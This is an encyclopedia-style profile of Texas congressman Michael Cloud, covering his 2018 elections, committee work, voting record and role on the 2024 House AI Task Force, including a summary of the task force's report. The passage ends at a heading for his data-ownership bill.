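# Michael Cloud: Texas Media Work, Congress and the House AI Task Force

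## Media work, county politics and the 2018 elections

Michael Cloud is a Republican from Victoria, Texas, who has represented the state's 27th congressional district in the US House of Representatives since July 2018. Readers who follow AI policy are most likely to know him as one of the 24 members whom House Republican and Democratic leaders appointed to a bipartisan task force on artificial intelligence in 2024. Before Congress, he ran a church's media department, owned a small video company and held party posts. He was on the ballot four times in 2018.

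### Church media and party posts

Cloud, a native of Baton Rouge, Louisiana, finished high school in Miamisburg, Ohio, in 1993, according to *Michael Cloud*, his entry in LegiList's online directory of legislators. He then studied mass media communications at Oral Roberts University, a Christian university in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and received his bachelor's degree in 1997. That year he became media and communications director of Faith Family Church in Victoria, according to Vote Smart, an organisation that compiles the biographies and voting records of American politicians. He stayed until 2008 and held the job again from 2011 to 2015, for a total of about fifteen years.

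Cloud started his own business, Bright Idea Media, in 2008. His campaign, Cloud for Congress, describes him in *Meet Michael Cloud* as the founder of a video production company. The newspaper The Hill called the business a small media production and public relations firm in *Republican wins right to replace Farenthold in Congress*. Published outlines of his career show no work in engineering, computing or law.

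Cloud's political work began in 2010, when he became chair of the Victoria County Republican Party, a post he held until 2017. In Texas the parties conduct their own primary elections, so county chairs help run them. Primary voters choose the chair for a two-year term. The chair presides over a committee of precinct chairs, accepts applications from candidates for county and precinct offices, appoints the election judges who run the polling places on primary day (with the committee's approval) and canvasses the returns. Many chairs contract with the county's election office to handle the practical work of the election. The chair also finds volunteers, raises money and holds the county convention. Seven years in the post would have made Cloud well known to Republican primary voters around Victoria, though probably not far beyond it.

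In 2016 Cloud also joined the State Republican Executive Committee, which governs the state party between conventions and has two members from each state senate district. He represented District 18 and still held the seat when he ran for Congress.

He entered that race in early October 2017, while the incumbent, Blake Farenthold, was still planning to run again. Cloud emphasized this timing in remarks in Port Lavaca the following February, which the Texas Tribune reported in *Defying earlier expectations, runoff to replace Rep. Blake Farenthold* (2018). He pointed out that he had entered before the news that shook up the race, and said the country needed people with the conviction to "stand up to a culture of corruption in Washington, D.C." His campaign biography says that he had not aspired to national office, that others urged him to run, and that after discussion and prayer with his wife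 he "felt God's call to run." The two accounts are compatible, and both come from Cloud's side. The Tribune described him as a "constitutional conservative" who stressed border security and a smaller federal government, and did not include technology among the themes it reported.

### A vacant seat and an emergency election

Farenthold, a Republican from Corpus Christi, had held the seat since 2011. Late in 2017 it emerged that he had used $84,000 of public money to settle a sexual harassment claim. He promised to repay the money and announced in December that he would not seek another term. He resigned abruptly on April 6, 2018, while the House Ethics Committee was investigating him, and by the end of June he still had not repaid the money. The Texas Tribune reported in *Michael Cloud wins special election to fill U.S. Rep. Blake Farenthold's seat* (2018) that Governor Greg Abbott had asked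 Farenthold to put the $84,000 towards the cost of the special election, and that Farenthold refused.

Under the ordinary rules, the district would have had no representative until at least November. Abbott explained why in an April 24 proclamation, *Governor Abbott Orders Emergency Special Election For The 27th Congressional District* (2018). Texas normally holds special elections, which fill the rest of an unfinished term, on a few fixed dates, and the only workable one left in 2018 was November 6. If nobody had won a majority that day, the runoff would probably have fallen well into January 2019, after the term had ended.

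State law allowed a faster emergency special election, held from the 36th to the 49th day after the governor's order, but a separate rule on filing deadlines pushed the earliest possible date back to the 46th day. Federal law requires officials to send ballots to troops and citizens overseas at least 45 days before a federal election. Even for a vote on the 49th day, officials would have had to settle the list of candidates and send overseas ballots within four days of the order. Abbott concluded that no date before November could satisfy both state and federal law.

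Abbott cited Hurricane Harvey to get around this. Harvey had hit the Texas coast in late August 2017, and every county in the district was still under a disaster declaration. A section of the Texas Government Code lets the governor suspend statutes that would hinder "necessary action in coping with a disaster." Abbott argued that relief depended heavily on decisions in Washington, so leaving the district without a vote there would slow the recovery. He asked the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, whether he could use this power in a letter of April 19, which the Texas Tribune covered in *Abbott wants special election for Farenthold seat as soon as possible* (2018). Paxton replied four days later in *Opinion No. KP-0191* (2018) that a court would likely agree with the governor. The opinion was not binding, as the Texas Tribune noted in *Texas AG Paxton gives Abbott green light on sped-up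 special election* (2018).

The next day Abbott ordered the election for June 30, 67 days away. That was well outside the emergency window and gave overseas voters exactly their 45 days. Candidates had three days, until April 27, to file. Roll Call, in *Special Election For Farenthold's Seat Set For June 30* (2018), wrote of "legal gymnastics," which seems fair. The statute is about coping with a disaster, and Abbott was using it eight months after the storm to elect someone who would serve for about six months. But waiting until November would have left the district, which still needed federal money, without a representative for at least seven months, and for close to nine if no candidate won a majority.

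The order also meant that two races for the same seat ran at the same time. The race for the full term starting in January 2019 was already under way when Farenthold resigned. The parties had held their primaries on March 6, and the Republican and Democratic contests had both gone to runoffs. The special election covered only the rest of Farenthold's term.

The primary and the special election also had different rules. In a Texas primary, each party votes separately, and if no candidate wins more than half the vote, the top two meet in a runoff. In a special election, candidates of every party share a single ballot, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Texas special election reporting* (2018). A candidate who wins a majority takes the seat without a runoff. Otherwise the top two go to a runoff, even if they belong to the same party.

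### Four votes in eight months

The official figures below come from the Federal Election Commission's *Federal Elections 2018* (2019) and, for June 30, from the canvass in the Texas Secretary of State's *Race Summary Report* (2018).

| Date in 2018 | Contest | Cloud | Nearest rival | Votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Republican primary, next term | 14,920 (33.8%) | Bech Bruun, 15,919 (36.1%) | 44,108 |
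| May 22 | Republican runoff, next term | 15,249 (61.0%) | Bech Bruun, 9,741 (39.0%) | 24,990 |
| June 30 | Special election, rest of old term | 19,872 (54.8%) | Eric Holguin, 11,599 (32.0%) | 36,291 |
| November 6 | General election, next term | 125,118 (60.3%) | Eric Holguin, 75,929 (36.6%) | 207,421 |

Bruun was the favourite in March. He had chaired the state's water development board and worked for former governor Rick Perry, who endorsed him, as did several state officials. By mid-February he had raised about $272,000 to Cloud's $83,000. Many observers expected him to win the six-way primary outright or come close. He finished 999 votes ahead of Cloud.

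Cloud and Bruun then competed over who was more conservative on spending, which was awkward in a district that wanted hurricane aid. The largest package of Harvey aid so far had come attached to a big budget bill in February. Bruun told the Tribune he would have voted for the bill because his district needed the money. Cloud's campaign did not say whether he would have, and Cloud did not respond to the paper's interview requests.

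All four eliminated Republicans endorsed Cloud for the runoff, as did Ron Paul, a libertarian-leaning former congressman who had represented part of the district. On April 16 Cloud also won the backing of the Club for Growth, a wealthy national group that supports advocates of low taxes and low spending in Republican primaries. Its super PAC, a committee that may spend without limit if it does not coordinate with the candidate, ran advertisements calling Bruun a "career bureaucrat" and, The Texas Tribune (2018) reported, a "swamp creature" who opposed term limits. Another advertisement described Cloud and Paul as "tough defenders of liberty," according to The Washington Times (2018).

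The Club later said its super PAC had spent over $590,000 and its members had given about $88,000 directly to Cloud's 2018 campaigns. ProPublica's *Texas's 27th District House Race* lists a higher figure for the super PAC, $641,577 by May 19. The higher figure is nearly eight times what Cloud had raised by mid-February and about 86% of what his campaign raised over the whole election cycle. House Freedom Action, a super PAC allied with the Freedom Caucus (the group of very conservative House Republicans that Cloud later joined), spent another $93,000.

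The money surely helped Cloud win the runoff, but he had nearly caught Bruun before the Club endorsed anyone, and the other four candidates, who had taken 30% of the primary vote between them, already supported him. Turnout fell by more than two fifths, as it often does in runoffs. Most of Cloud's 22-point margin came from the collapse in Bruun's vote, which fell by 6,178 between March and May while Cloud's rose by only 329. Vote totals alone cannot show whether the advertisements kept Bruun's supporters at home or those supporters were less committed to begin with.

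The special election followed five weeks later, with nine names on the ballot. Leaders of both parties tried to unite their voters behind one candidate, the Republicans to avoid a runoff and the Democrats to force one. Democratic leaders chose Eric Holguin, a former staff member of the New York City comptroller's office. Like Cloud, he had finished second in his party's March primary and then won the runoff. Bruun endorsed Cloud, as did Abbott in the closing days. Bruun's name stayed on the ballot because the filing deadline had fallen nearly a month before the May runoff, and he received 1,571 votes.

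Cloud received 19,872 of the 36,291 votes cast, 1,726 more than the 18,146 he needed to win without a runoff. A runoff would probably have been held in September, leaving the winner perhaps four months in office.

County figures in the Texas Secretary of State's *2018 Special Election, US Representative, District 27* (2018) show that most of Cloud's margin above 50% came from Victoria County, his home county, where he had been party chair. He won 4,347 of the 5,879 votes there, or 74%. In Nueces County, which includes Corpus Christi and cast just over half of all the votes, he won about 44% and led Holguin by only 8,004 to 7,787. Without Victoria County, he would still have had 51% of the vote, but only 319 votes more than half.

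Holguin dismissed the result as a vote "just to fill the remainder of a lame-duck term" and said the November election mattered more. The June 30 election was indeed small, drawing fewer voters than the Republican primary alone.

Cloud took the oath on the House floor on July 10 and cast his first vote soon after. In brief remarks quoted in the Texas Tribune's *Republican Michael Cloud sworn in as Texas' newest congressman* (2018), he prayed that members would have "the courage and the strength to do what's right." He moved into Farenthold's old office in Washington and began opening district offices in Victoria and Corpus Christi, four months before he faced Holguin again.

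Nearly six times as many people voted in November as in June, and Cloud's share rose somewhat, to 60.3% against Holguin's 36.6%. An independent, James Duerr, and a Libertarian, Daniel Tinus, split the remaining 3%. Cloud's lead of just under 24 points almost matched Farenthold's and Donald Trump's winning margins in the district in 2016, so the scandal had removed the Republican incumbent but done the party little other harm. Cloud has won every election for the seat since, including those held after Texas redrew the district.

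## Committee posts and voting record in the House

Cloud has worked mainly on the House Oversight and Appropriations committees. The Oversight Committee investigates federal agencies and handles bills on how they work, including their use of AI. The Appropriations Committee writes the annual bills that set what agencies may spend.

| Congress | Committees and other posts |
|---|---|
| 116th (2019–20) | Oversight; Science, Space and Technology |
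| 117th (2021–22) | Oversight; Agriculture |
| 118th (2023–24) | Appropriations; Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic; Oversight again from December 2023; AI Task Force from February 2024 |
| 119th (2025–26) | Appropriations, as vice chair of its Energy and Water subcommittee; Oversight, including its subcommittee on government efficiency |

Cloud was a returning member of the House Oversight Committee in January 2021, according to the committee's *Comer Welcomes Republicans to the Oversight Committee for the 117th Congress* (2021). Democrats controlled the House from 2019 to 2022, so his party could not set the agenda, but he could still question witnesses, write to agencies and offer amendments.

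Cloud left Oversight when he joined Appropriations in January 2023. His name is missing from that month's list of Republican members in the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Welcomes New and Returning Members to the Oversight Committee* (2023). House Republicans usually expect appropriators to give up their other standing committees. Cloud continued investigative work on the coronavirus subcommittee, which FOX 7 Austin's *Incumbent Michael Cloud wins US House District 27 seat* (2024) lists among his posts. He returned to Oversight on December 7, 2023, filling one of two vacancies. The House Oversight Committee's announcement, *Comer Welcomes New Committee Members* (2023), presents him as a new member, but a notice from his own office says the committee "welcomes back" Cloud. That notice appears in a list of his web pages kept at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

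Sitting on both Oversight and Appropriations gives Cloud two ways to press the same agency. He can question its director in public at Oversight hearings. On Appropriations, he can try to limit how the agency uses its money, as he did in 2026 when he spoke for an amendment to stop federal law enforcement from buying personal data. He cannot do much alone on either committee, because the chair generally controls subpoenas and a spending limit has to pass both chambers and get the president's signature.

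The House Appropriations Committee has twelve subcommittees, which review the president's budget requests and hold hearings before setting spending levels, according to LegiList. Cloud became vice chair of the Energy and Water subcommittee in the 119th Congress and kept his seats on two others, as his office announced in *Cloud Appointed Vice Chair of Energy & Water Subcommittee*. A vice chair can preside when the chair is away but has only one vote. The Energy and Water bill funds the Department of Energy, the Army Corps of Engineers, the Bureau of Reclamation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. His other two subcommittees are Interior, which also covers the Environmental Protection Agency, and Financial Services and General Government, which covers the Internal Revenue Service and the federal courts.

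On the Oversight Committee, Cloud sits on the Military and Foreign Affairs subcommittee, according to his office, and on the Delivering on Government Efficiency subcommittee, formed in 2025. The latter shares its initials with the Trump administration's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and Cloud's office said the subcommittee would reduce waste and work alongside that department. The subcommittee can expose spending through hearings but cannot cancel it.

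In 2026 Cloud also joined Oversight's Task Force on Defending Constitutional Rights and Exposing Institutional Abuses, led by Brandon Gill, another Texas Republican. According to a newsletter from Cloud's office, its subjects are illegal race-based discrimination, abuse of welfare programs and the suppression of Americans' speech. Cloud presented it as a follow-up to DOGE, which in his view had exposed waste without establishing who was "pushing and funding these harmful agendas."

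### The Dismantle DEI Act

Some of the same concerns lie behind Cloud's most prominent bill, the Dismantle DEI Act, which he introduced with JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio, on June 12, 2024. Donald Trump chose Vance as his running mate about a month later. DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, and refers to programs meant to recruit and support people from under-represented groups. The bill would eliminate all DEI positions in the federal government and stop federal contractors from requiring DEI statements or training, as Sibarium (2024) reported in *Republicans Introduce Bill To Ban DEI in Government, Federal Contracting*. It would also bar federal grants for diversity initiatives. Such grants support many DEI programs in science and medicine, so the ban would reach well beyond government.

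The Oversight Committee approved the bill on party lines on November 20, 2024, Acenas (2024) reported in *House Panel Advances Dismantle DEI Act*. The vote was 23 to 17. Cloud told the committee that DEI "undermines the progress we've made" since the abolition of slavery, according to Fox News' *'Squad' member Rep. Pressley fumes over GOP's anti-DEI bill*. He also objected to the cost. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, quoted him as saying that the health department alone had about 300 employees doing DEI work and spent nearly $40 million on it. Demelza Baer of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law called the bill "dangerous and regressive" and said its real purpose was to reverse civil rights gains, including those of LGBTQ people.

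Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, angrily told Republicans on the committee to keep Martin Luther King's name out of their mouths. Although she opposed the bill, she also secured an amendment exempting historically black colleges and universities from the grant restrictions. Cloud's spokesman later cited that amendment to The Epoch Times as evidence that the bill was not aimed at black institutions.

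The full House did not vote on the bill before that Congress ended. Cloud reintroduced it in 2025, and the House referred it to the Oversight Committee and eight others, as GovInfo's *Dismantle DEI Act of 2025* (2025) records. By then President Trump had already ordered agencies to close their DEI offices, which achieved much of what Cloud wanted. But a later president could revoke those orders without the act of Congress needed to repeal a law.

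### Gun records

Cloud has pressed the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) for years about its gun sales records. A licensed dealer that goes out of business must send its sales records to the bureau, which uses them to trace guns found at crime scenes. Reports in 2021 indicated that the ATF was processing more than 54 million of these records a year. Cloud's office followed up and found that the bureau had collected nearly 921 million and was scanning them into what the office calls a "digital, searchable database."

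Federal law forbids the ATF to create a national gun registry, and Cloud argues that it has built one anyway. The bureau says its staff cannot search the scanned images by a buyer's name. Even if that is true, the main difference between the archive and a registry is a software setting, since text recognition could turn the images into an index of gun owners. Cloud's worry is therefore reasonable, but the number of records alone does not prove that a registry exists.

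He has twice introduced a bill to dismantle the database, and he wrote to the bureau again in November 2025. In 2026 he questioned its director, Robert Cekada, at an Oversight hearing on data leaks and the treatment of gun owners. According to Cloud, Cekada acknowledged that the ATF had subscribed to a cellphone data service without writing guidelines for its use.

### Energy and water

Cloud's energy work is closer to ordinary constituency business. The Port of Corpus Christi exports large amounts of crude oil and liquefied natural gas. When Cloud became vice chair of Energy and Water, he said the post would let him advocate "America-first energy policies."

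In November 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a construction permit for Long Mott Energy, a new nuclear project in Cloud's district, at the chemical company Dow's Seadrift site in Calhoun County. Cloud joined executives from Dow and X-energy, the reactor's developer, at the commission's headquarters for the occasion, according to a November 9 release from his office. The companies plan four small gas-cooled reactors, which would supply the plant with steam and electricity. The permit lets them build the reactors, but they need a separate licence to run them.

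The commission is an independent regulator, so Cloud could not grant the permit himself. He represents the county, and his subcommittee drafts the bill that funds both the commission and the Department of Energy, which has helped pay for X-energy's design.

Water is a more pressing problem around Corpus Christi, where a proposed desalination plant would need a great deal of money. In 2026 the Trump administration removed a $30 million cap on federal funding for large desalination projects. Cloud said the cap had made such funding "virtually impossible" and that he had pressed for its removal through years of meetings and legislative requests. This is his own account, so it is hard to tell how much difference he made. Removing the cap did not fund a plant, and Cloud said he was still working to secure the money.

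### Place in the party

Cloud is on the right of his party and sits on the Freedom Caucus's board of directors, according to Cloud for Congress. The caucus is small, and its Texas membership fell from five to three during the 2023–24 Congress, The Texas Tribune reported when Troy Nehls resigned from the caucus. Its influence comes from narrow Republican majorities, which allow a few members to block their own leaders.

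The clearest example came in January 2023, when Republicans held 222 seats and Kevin McCarthy needed nearly all of them to become Speaker. On the first ballot Cloud voted for Jim Jordan of Ohio. He opposed McCarthy through eleven ballots, then switched on the twelfth after McCarthy made concessions. McCarthy won on the fifteenth. Under the new rules, any single member could force a vote on removing the Speaker, and members would have 72 hours to read a bill before voting on it. Conservatives also gained seats on the Rules Committee, which decides what reaches the floor. Cloud and another holdout, Andrew Clyde of Georgia, joined the Appropriations Committee the same month, so their appointments may have been part of the bargain.

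In October 2023 eight Republicans, not including Cloud, joined the Democrats to remove McCarthy under the new rule. Cloud backed Jordan for the vacancy, saying in *Congressman Cloud's Statement on Supporting Jim Jordan for Speaker of the House* (2023) that the House needed to break "the cycle of Swamp politics." When the party nominated Steve Scalise instead, Cloud and Chip Roy were the two Texans who still refused to support him, according to The Texas Tribune. Scalise withdrew, Jordan lost on the floor, and the House elected Mike Johnson, who appointed Cloud to the AI Task Force the following February.

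Cloud was equally stubborn about spending while Joe Biden was president. In May 2023 he was one of 71 House Republicans who voted against McCarthy's deal with Biden, which suspended the federal debt limit in exchange for caps on some spending. That September he was one of four Texans who helped defeat a Republican bill to keep the government open. He was more flexible under Trump. Texas conservatives threatened to block the president's tax and spending bill in 2025, but Cloud and every other Republican in the delegation eventually voted for it, even though the Congressional Budget Office expected it to add trillions of dollars to deficits.

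Some of his other votes put him in a minority of his party. He was one of 49 House Republicans who voted in 2021 to repeal the 2002 authorization for war in Iraq, and one of 47 who voted in 2023 to withdraw US troops from Syria. In 2022 he was among 39 who supported higher fees on large corporate mergers to help pay for antitrust enforcement.

After the 2020 presidential election, Cloud and 125 other House Republicans signed a brief supporting *Texas v. Pennsylvania*, in which Texas asked the Supreme Court to set aside the results in four states that Biden had won. The court declined to hear the case on December 11, 2020, because it found that Texas had no standing to challenge how other states ran their elections.

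In January 2026 Cloud was listed as a member of the Sharia-Free America Caucus, which seeks to ban sharia, or Islamic religious law, and to bar immigrants who adhere to it. The next month, the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights group, designated the caucus an anti-Muslim hate group. CAIR believes the caucus's agenda would in practice outlaw Islam nationwide.

### Elections since 2018

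Cloud's share of the vote rose in each of the next three general elections, according to figures in Ballotpedia's *Texas' 27th Congressional District election, 2026*.

| Year | Cloud in the Republican primary | Cloud in November | Democratic opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Unopposed | 172,305 (63.1%) | Ricardo De La Fuente, 34.9% |
| 2022 | 72.5%, against four others | 133,416 (64.4%) | Maclovio Perez Jr., 35.6% |
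| 2024 | 74.6%, against three others | 183,980 (66.0%) | Tanya Lloyd, 34.0% |

Texas Republicans then changed the district in August 2025, when the legislature redrew the state's congressional map several years ahead of schedule to win the party more seats. Democratic state representatives left Texas for a time in protest, calling the map racially discriminatory. Governor Abbott signed the map on August 29. A federal court blocked it in November as a likely racial gerrymander, but the Supreme Court allowed Texas to use it for the 2026 elections.

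The new 27th district gains Washington, Austin, Colorado and Fayette counties, half of Hays County and a small piece of Travis County, according to KWHI's *New Texas Congressional Map Signed Into Law*. It loses most of Nueces County, which includes Corpus Christi, to the 34th district, so from January 2027 another member will represent much of the area for which Cloud sought water money. The seat also becomes somewhat less Republican. Trump won about 64% of the 2024 vote within the old boundaries and about 60% within the new ones.

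Cloud beat his only challenger, Chris Hatley, in the Republican primary on March 3, 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Michael Cloud wins Republican nomination for U.S. House in Texas' 27th Congressional District* (2026). The Associated Press also reported that Lloyd won the Democratic nomination again. By the end of September 2025, Cloud had raised about $533,000 and Lloyd about $43,000. Forecasters rated the seat safely Republican that December.

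The November election was much harder for Texas Republicans than those forecasts implied. Democratic House candidates won more votes across the state than Republicans for the first time since 1992, although Republicans took 24 of the 38 seats. Cloud won re-election on November 3, but James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, led in Cloud's district by 51% to 46%, and Abbott won it by one point. Some of Cloud's voters must therefore have split their tickets or left the Senate race blank.

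## The House AI Task Force of 2024

Cloud's seat on the AI Task Force was his first post devoted to artificial intelligence. Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, announced the task force on February 20, 2024, and each appointed twelve members. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, chaired it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who described himself as a "recovering Computer Science major," was co-chair.

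The task force was asked to write a report on how Congress could keep the United States ahead in AI while considering "guardrails that may be appropriate" against current and emerging threats (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2024). The two leaders wanted the report to include guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals, developed in consultation with the committees of jurisdiction (the permanent committees that handle bills in each field). The task force could not pass a law or send a bill to the House floor, so a proposal on consumer privacy, for example, would still have to go through the Energy and Commerce Committee.

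Congress had passed little on AI by then. Efforts to legislate had stalled despite a year of high-level forums and proposals, according to Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024). Senate leaders had held closed forums with technology executives and their critics, and President Biden had issued an executive order on AI in October 2023.

### Why Cloud?

Cloud's office issued a release titled "Rep. Cloud Appointed to Congressional Task Force for Artificial Intelligence." The leaders did not explain why they chose each member. Johnson said the members "have AI expertise and represent the relevant committees of jurisdiction," and Cloud fits the committee description much better than the one about expertise. He had trained in mass media and run a video company, whereas Obernolte and Lieu had both studied computing.

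Cloud's committee assignments most likely explain his appointment. In February 2024 he sat on Oversight and Appropriations, which each have a say in how federal agencies use AI, and he had earlier served on the Science Committee. But Oversight and Appropriations would both have been represented on the task force without him. Ben Cline and Scott Franklin, two other Republicans on the task force, also sat on Appropriations, and task force members Eric Burlison and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sat on Oversight.

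Johnson may also have wanted members from the right of the party, where a report recommending new federal rules would meet the most Republican resistance. Members who had helped write the report would find it harder to attack. This inference also applies to Cline and Burlison, who belonged to the Freedom Caucus as Cloud did. Cloud's media background might have helped him get chosen, since much of the public worry about AI in early 2024 was about faked images and voices, but nothing in the leaders' announcement supports that guess.

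It is also hard to tell what Cloud did on the task force. The February announcement and the December one that accompanied the report, Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, contain statements from the same four people: Johnson, Jeffries, Obernolte and Lieu. Cloud appears in both only in the list of members, like the other 21 who did not lead the group. That is normal for a joint release and is not evidence that he was inactive or that he shaped any part of the report.

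### The report and its principles

The task force delivered its report on December 17, 2024, after consulting more than a hundred outside experts and officials. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) gives the report's length as 253 pages, while *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) gives it as 273. The difference probably comes from unnumbered or separately numbered pages at the front.

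By its own count, which Iyer and Hendrix quote, the report contains 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. The law firm Steptoe counted only 85 recommendations in its *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*. The task force's own figure is safer to use, though the difference is unimportant.

The chapters share seven principles. The first is to ask whether a problem is new. For instance, lending law already forbids a bank's software from turning down applicants because of their race, so Congress may need only to make sure that regulators can detect it. The task force also wanted Congress to promote innovation, protect people against AI's risks and harms, help the government use AI, and keep humans at the center of policy.

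The remaining two principles most shaped the report's direction. One was to regulate by sector, leaving each existing agency to deal with AI in its own field. The Food and Drug Administration would handle AI in medical devices, for example, and financial regulators would handle it in banking. The European Union, by contrast, had just adopted the AI Act, a single law that covers many industries. The other principle was to proceed in small steps, because the technology was changing too fast for Congress to settle the matter in one law. Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* reported that the task force wanted "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework" with a light touch.

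Sectoral regulation appeals to people who, like Cloud, dislike new federal agencies. Its weakness is that a general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice and screen job applicants, but no single sectoral regulator is responsible for the model itself. Regulators can act against particular uses, but there may be no regulator responsible for finding a fault that matters in every field.

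### Government use

Four of the fifteen chapters are most relevant to Cloud's work. The chapter on the government's own use of AI is closest to the Oversight Committee's business. Its most pointed finding was that agencies should be wary of letting algorithms inform their decisions. An official who sees a fraud warning beside a claimant's name may defer to it without checking, even if the software is presented as only advisory.

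The task force's main recommended safeguard was that agencies should tell people when AI plays a role in what the government does. Someone who knows that software helped reject their application can at least ask what information it used. But notice alone does not entitle that person to an answer or a new decision. Notice could also lose much of its value as AI becomes part of ordinary office software, because a warning on every letter would tell recipients very little.

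In the same chapter, the task force asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that writes technical standards, to develop guidelines for federal AI systems. It also called for better cybersecurity and data management, less paperwork, and more ways for people with AI skills to get government jobs. Agencies could do much of this without new regulation of private companies, which made it easy for the two parties to agree.

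The chapter overlaps somewhat with Cloud's complaint about the ATF's gun sales records, since AI makes searching and linking such records easier. But the chapter was about how agencies should manage AI systems, and even perfect notice and good data management would not resolve Cloud's complaint, which is that the government should not hold the database at all.

### Data privacy

The privacy chapter started from the fact that the United States has federal privacy rules for particular kinds of information, such as medical and credit records, but no general law on what companies may do with personal data. The task force found that AI could worsen privacy harms and that Americans have limited recourse for many of them. Developers want large amounts of data to train models, and a finished model can infer things about people that they never disclosed.

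It recommended that Congress look for ways to give researchers and developers access to data while protecting privacy. One such method is to train on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones without copying any individual's. It also recommended that privacy laws apply generally and remain neutral about technology, so that the same misuse of data would be illegal whether a company used AI or a spreadsheet.

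Neither recommendation settled the disputes that have held up a national privacy law for years, mainly whether individuals could sue companies and whether the law would override stronger state laws. Six months earlier, the House Energy and Commerce Committee had cancelled a planned vote on a bipartisan privacy bill, and the task force had no power to make members compromise.

The chapter also offered little on the government's own collection of data about citizens, the issue Cloud has pressed hardest. A law that lets an AI company use medical records safely would not stop a federal agency from buying phone location data. So his work on surveillance cannot count as an attempt to carry out these two recommendations, though both concern privacy.

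### Energy and data centers

AI models run in data centers, warehouses of computers that need a lot of electricity. The task force found that growing demand for AI was straining the power grid and that the country needed a strong grid for its economy and security. Planning mattered because a company can often build a data center faster than a utility can add a power plant or a long transmission line.

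The task force recommended more federal research into efficient hardware, software and energy technology, along with better tracking and forecasting of data centers' power use. It also wanted common measures of energy use and efficiency. Without them, a utility cannot easily compare one company's forecasts with another's or tell how much new capacity it will need.

The task force's recommendation with the most direct consequences for households was that new infrastructure should be paid for mainly by the customers who benefit from it. If a utility builds a line to serve one data center and spreads the cost across everyone's bills, residents subsidize the data center. The principle can be hard to apply because a new line may also make supply more reliable for the neighbours. Congress also could not easily impose an answer, because state commissions set most retail electricity rates.

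Cloud had no connection to the task force's work until the next Congress, when he became vice chair of the Energy and Water subcommittee. That subcommittee funds the Department of Energy, which would carry out much of the research the task force wanted.

### Preemption

The task force was most cautious about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. States had begun to act while Congress debated. Colorado, for instance, passed a law in May 2024 on AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Companies complained that they might soon face fifty sets of rules, while supporters of state action replied that there were no federal rules to replace the state ones.

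The task force found that Congress could use preemption to pursue various goals, but that it raised complicated legal and policy questions. A preemptive federal law may set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. It may also override state law on one subject and leave other state laws in place. For example, a ban on state rules for testing AI models need not affect a state law against using AI to impersonate a candidate.

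The task force recommended studying the federal and state rules that already applied to AI in each sector. It did not ask Congress to override state AI laws or to leave them in place. The AI moratorium that House Republicans proposed in 2025 therefore went well beyond anything the task force had agreed on, and Cloud's membership does not show whether he supported it.

The same caution applies to the rest of the report. Lieu said that it reflected the members' "shared vision" despite their "wide spectrum of political views," but a member can accept a long compromise document while disliking parts of it. In the chapter on civil rights, for example, the task force warned against discriminatory decisions by AI systems. Four weeks earlier, the Oversight Committee had approved Cloud's bill to abolish federal diversity programs. Cloud maintains that those programs are themselves discriminatory,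 so the bill doesn't contradict the warning, but he and Ocasio-Cortez could easily have agreed to the same sentence about discrimination and meant different things by it.

### Praise and doubts

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the report. In the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), Jordan Crenshaw, who leads its technology center, said the findings and recommendations "closely align" with the Chamber's call for regulation by sector and according to risk. Crenshaw also praised the report's attention to small businesses. The Chamber had good reason to be pleased, as the task force had proposed neither a new AI regulator nor a licence for developing powerful models.

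That restraint is also the basis for the charge that the report was too cautious. In February the leaders had promised policy proposals, and Obernolte had said the report would detail "the regulatory standards and congressional actions needed" to protect consumers and encourage investment. Kudrin and colleagues described the report as containing policy proposals. But on privacy and preemption, where companies and consumer groups disagreed most, it mainly recommended exploring, studying and keeping the law general. A committee would have had to settle the arguments the task force left open before turning those recommendations into a bill.

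The report also had no chapter specifically on the danger that people might lose control of very capable AI systems, though it had chapters on agriculture and small business. Many AI researchers had publicly warned of that danger in 2023. Regulation by sector is poorly suited to it, because the risk would come from the model itself, whatever industry used it.

The task force's defenders can fairly answer that it had ten months, no power to legislate and members who disagreed on most other issues. Getting all of them to support even a modest document was an achievement, and its descriptions of the issues gave other members of Congress a common starting point. Lieu acknowledged its limits, calling it "only the first step" and saying of the speed of change in AI that "we don't know what we don't know."

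The report also came at an awkward time, because Republicans were about to take full control of Congress and the White House, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) noted, and so needed Democratic votes in the House less. The task force ended with that Congress in early January 2025. On January 20, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had driven much of the agency work described in the government chapter. The standing committees were free to take up or ignore the 89 recommendations.

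## Bills, votes and statements on data, surveillance and AI

Most of what Cloud has written about technology concerns who may collect information about Americans. His main bill on this is the You Own the Data Act, which he calls YODA. He introduced a version in May 2023 as H.R. 3045, with two Republican cosponsors, Dan Bishop of North Carolina and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida. The bill went to a subcommittee of the Energy and Commerce Committee and stayed there, according to LegiScan's *US HB3045* (2023).

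Cloud reintroduced the bill as H.R. 8652 on May 4, 2026. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee again, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The You Own the Data Act

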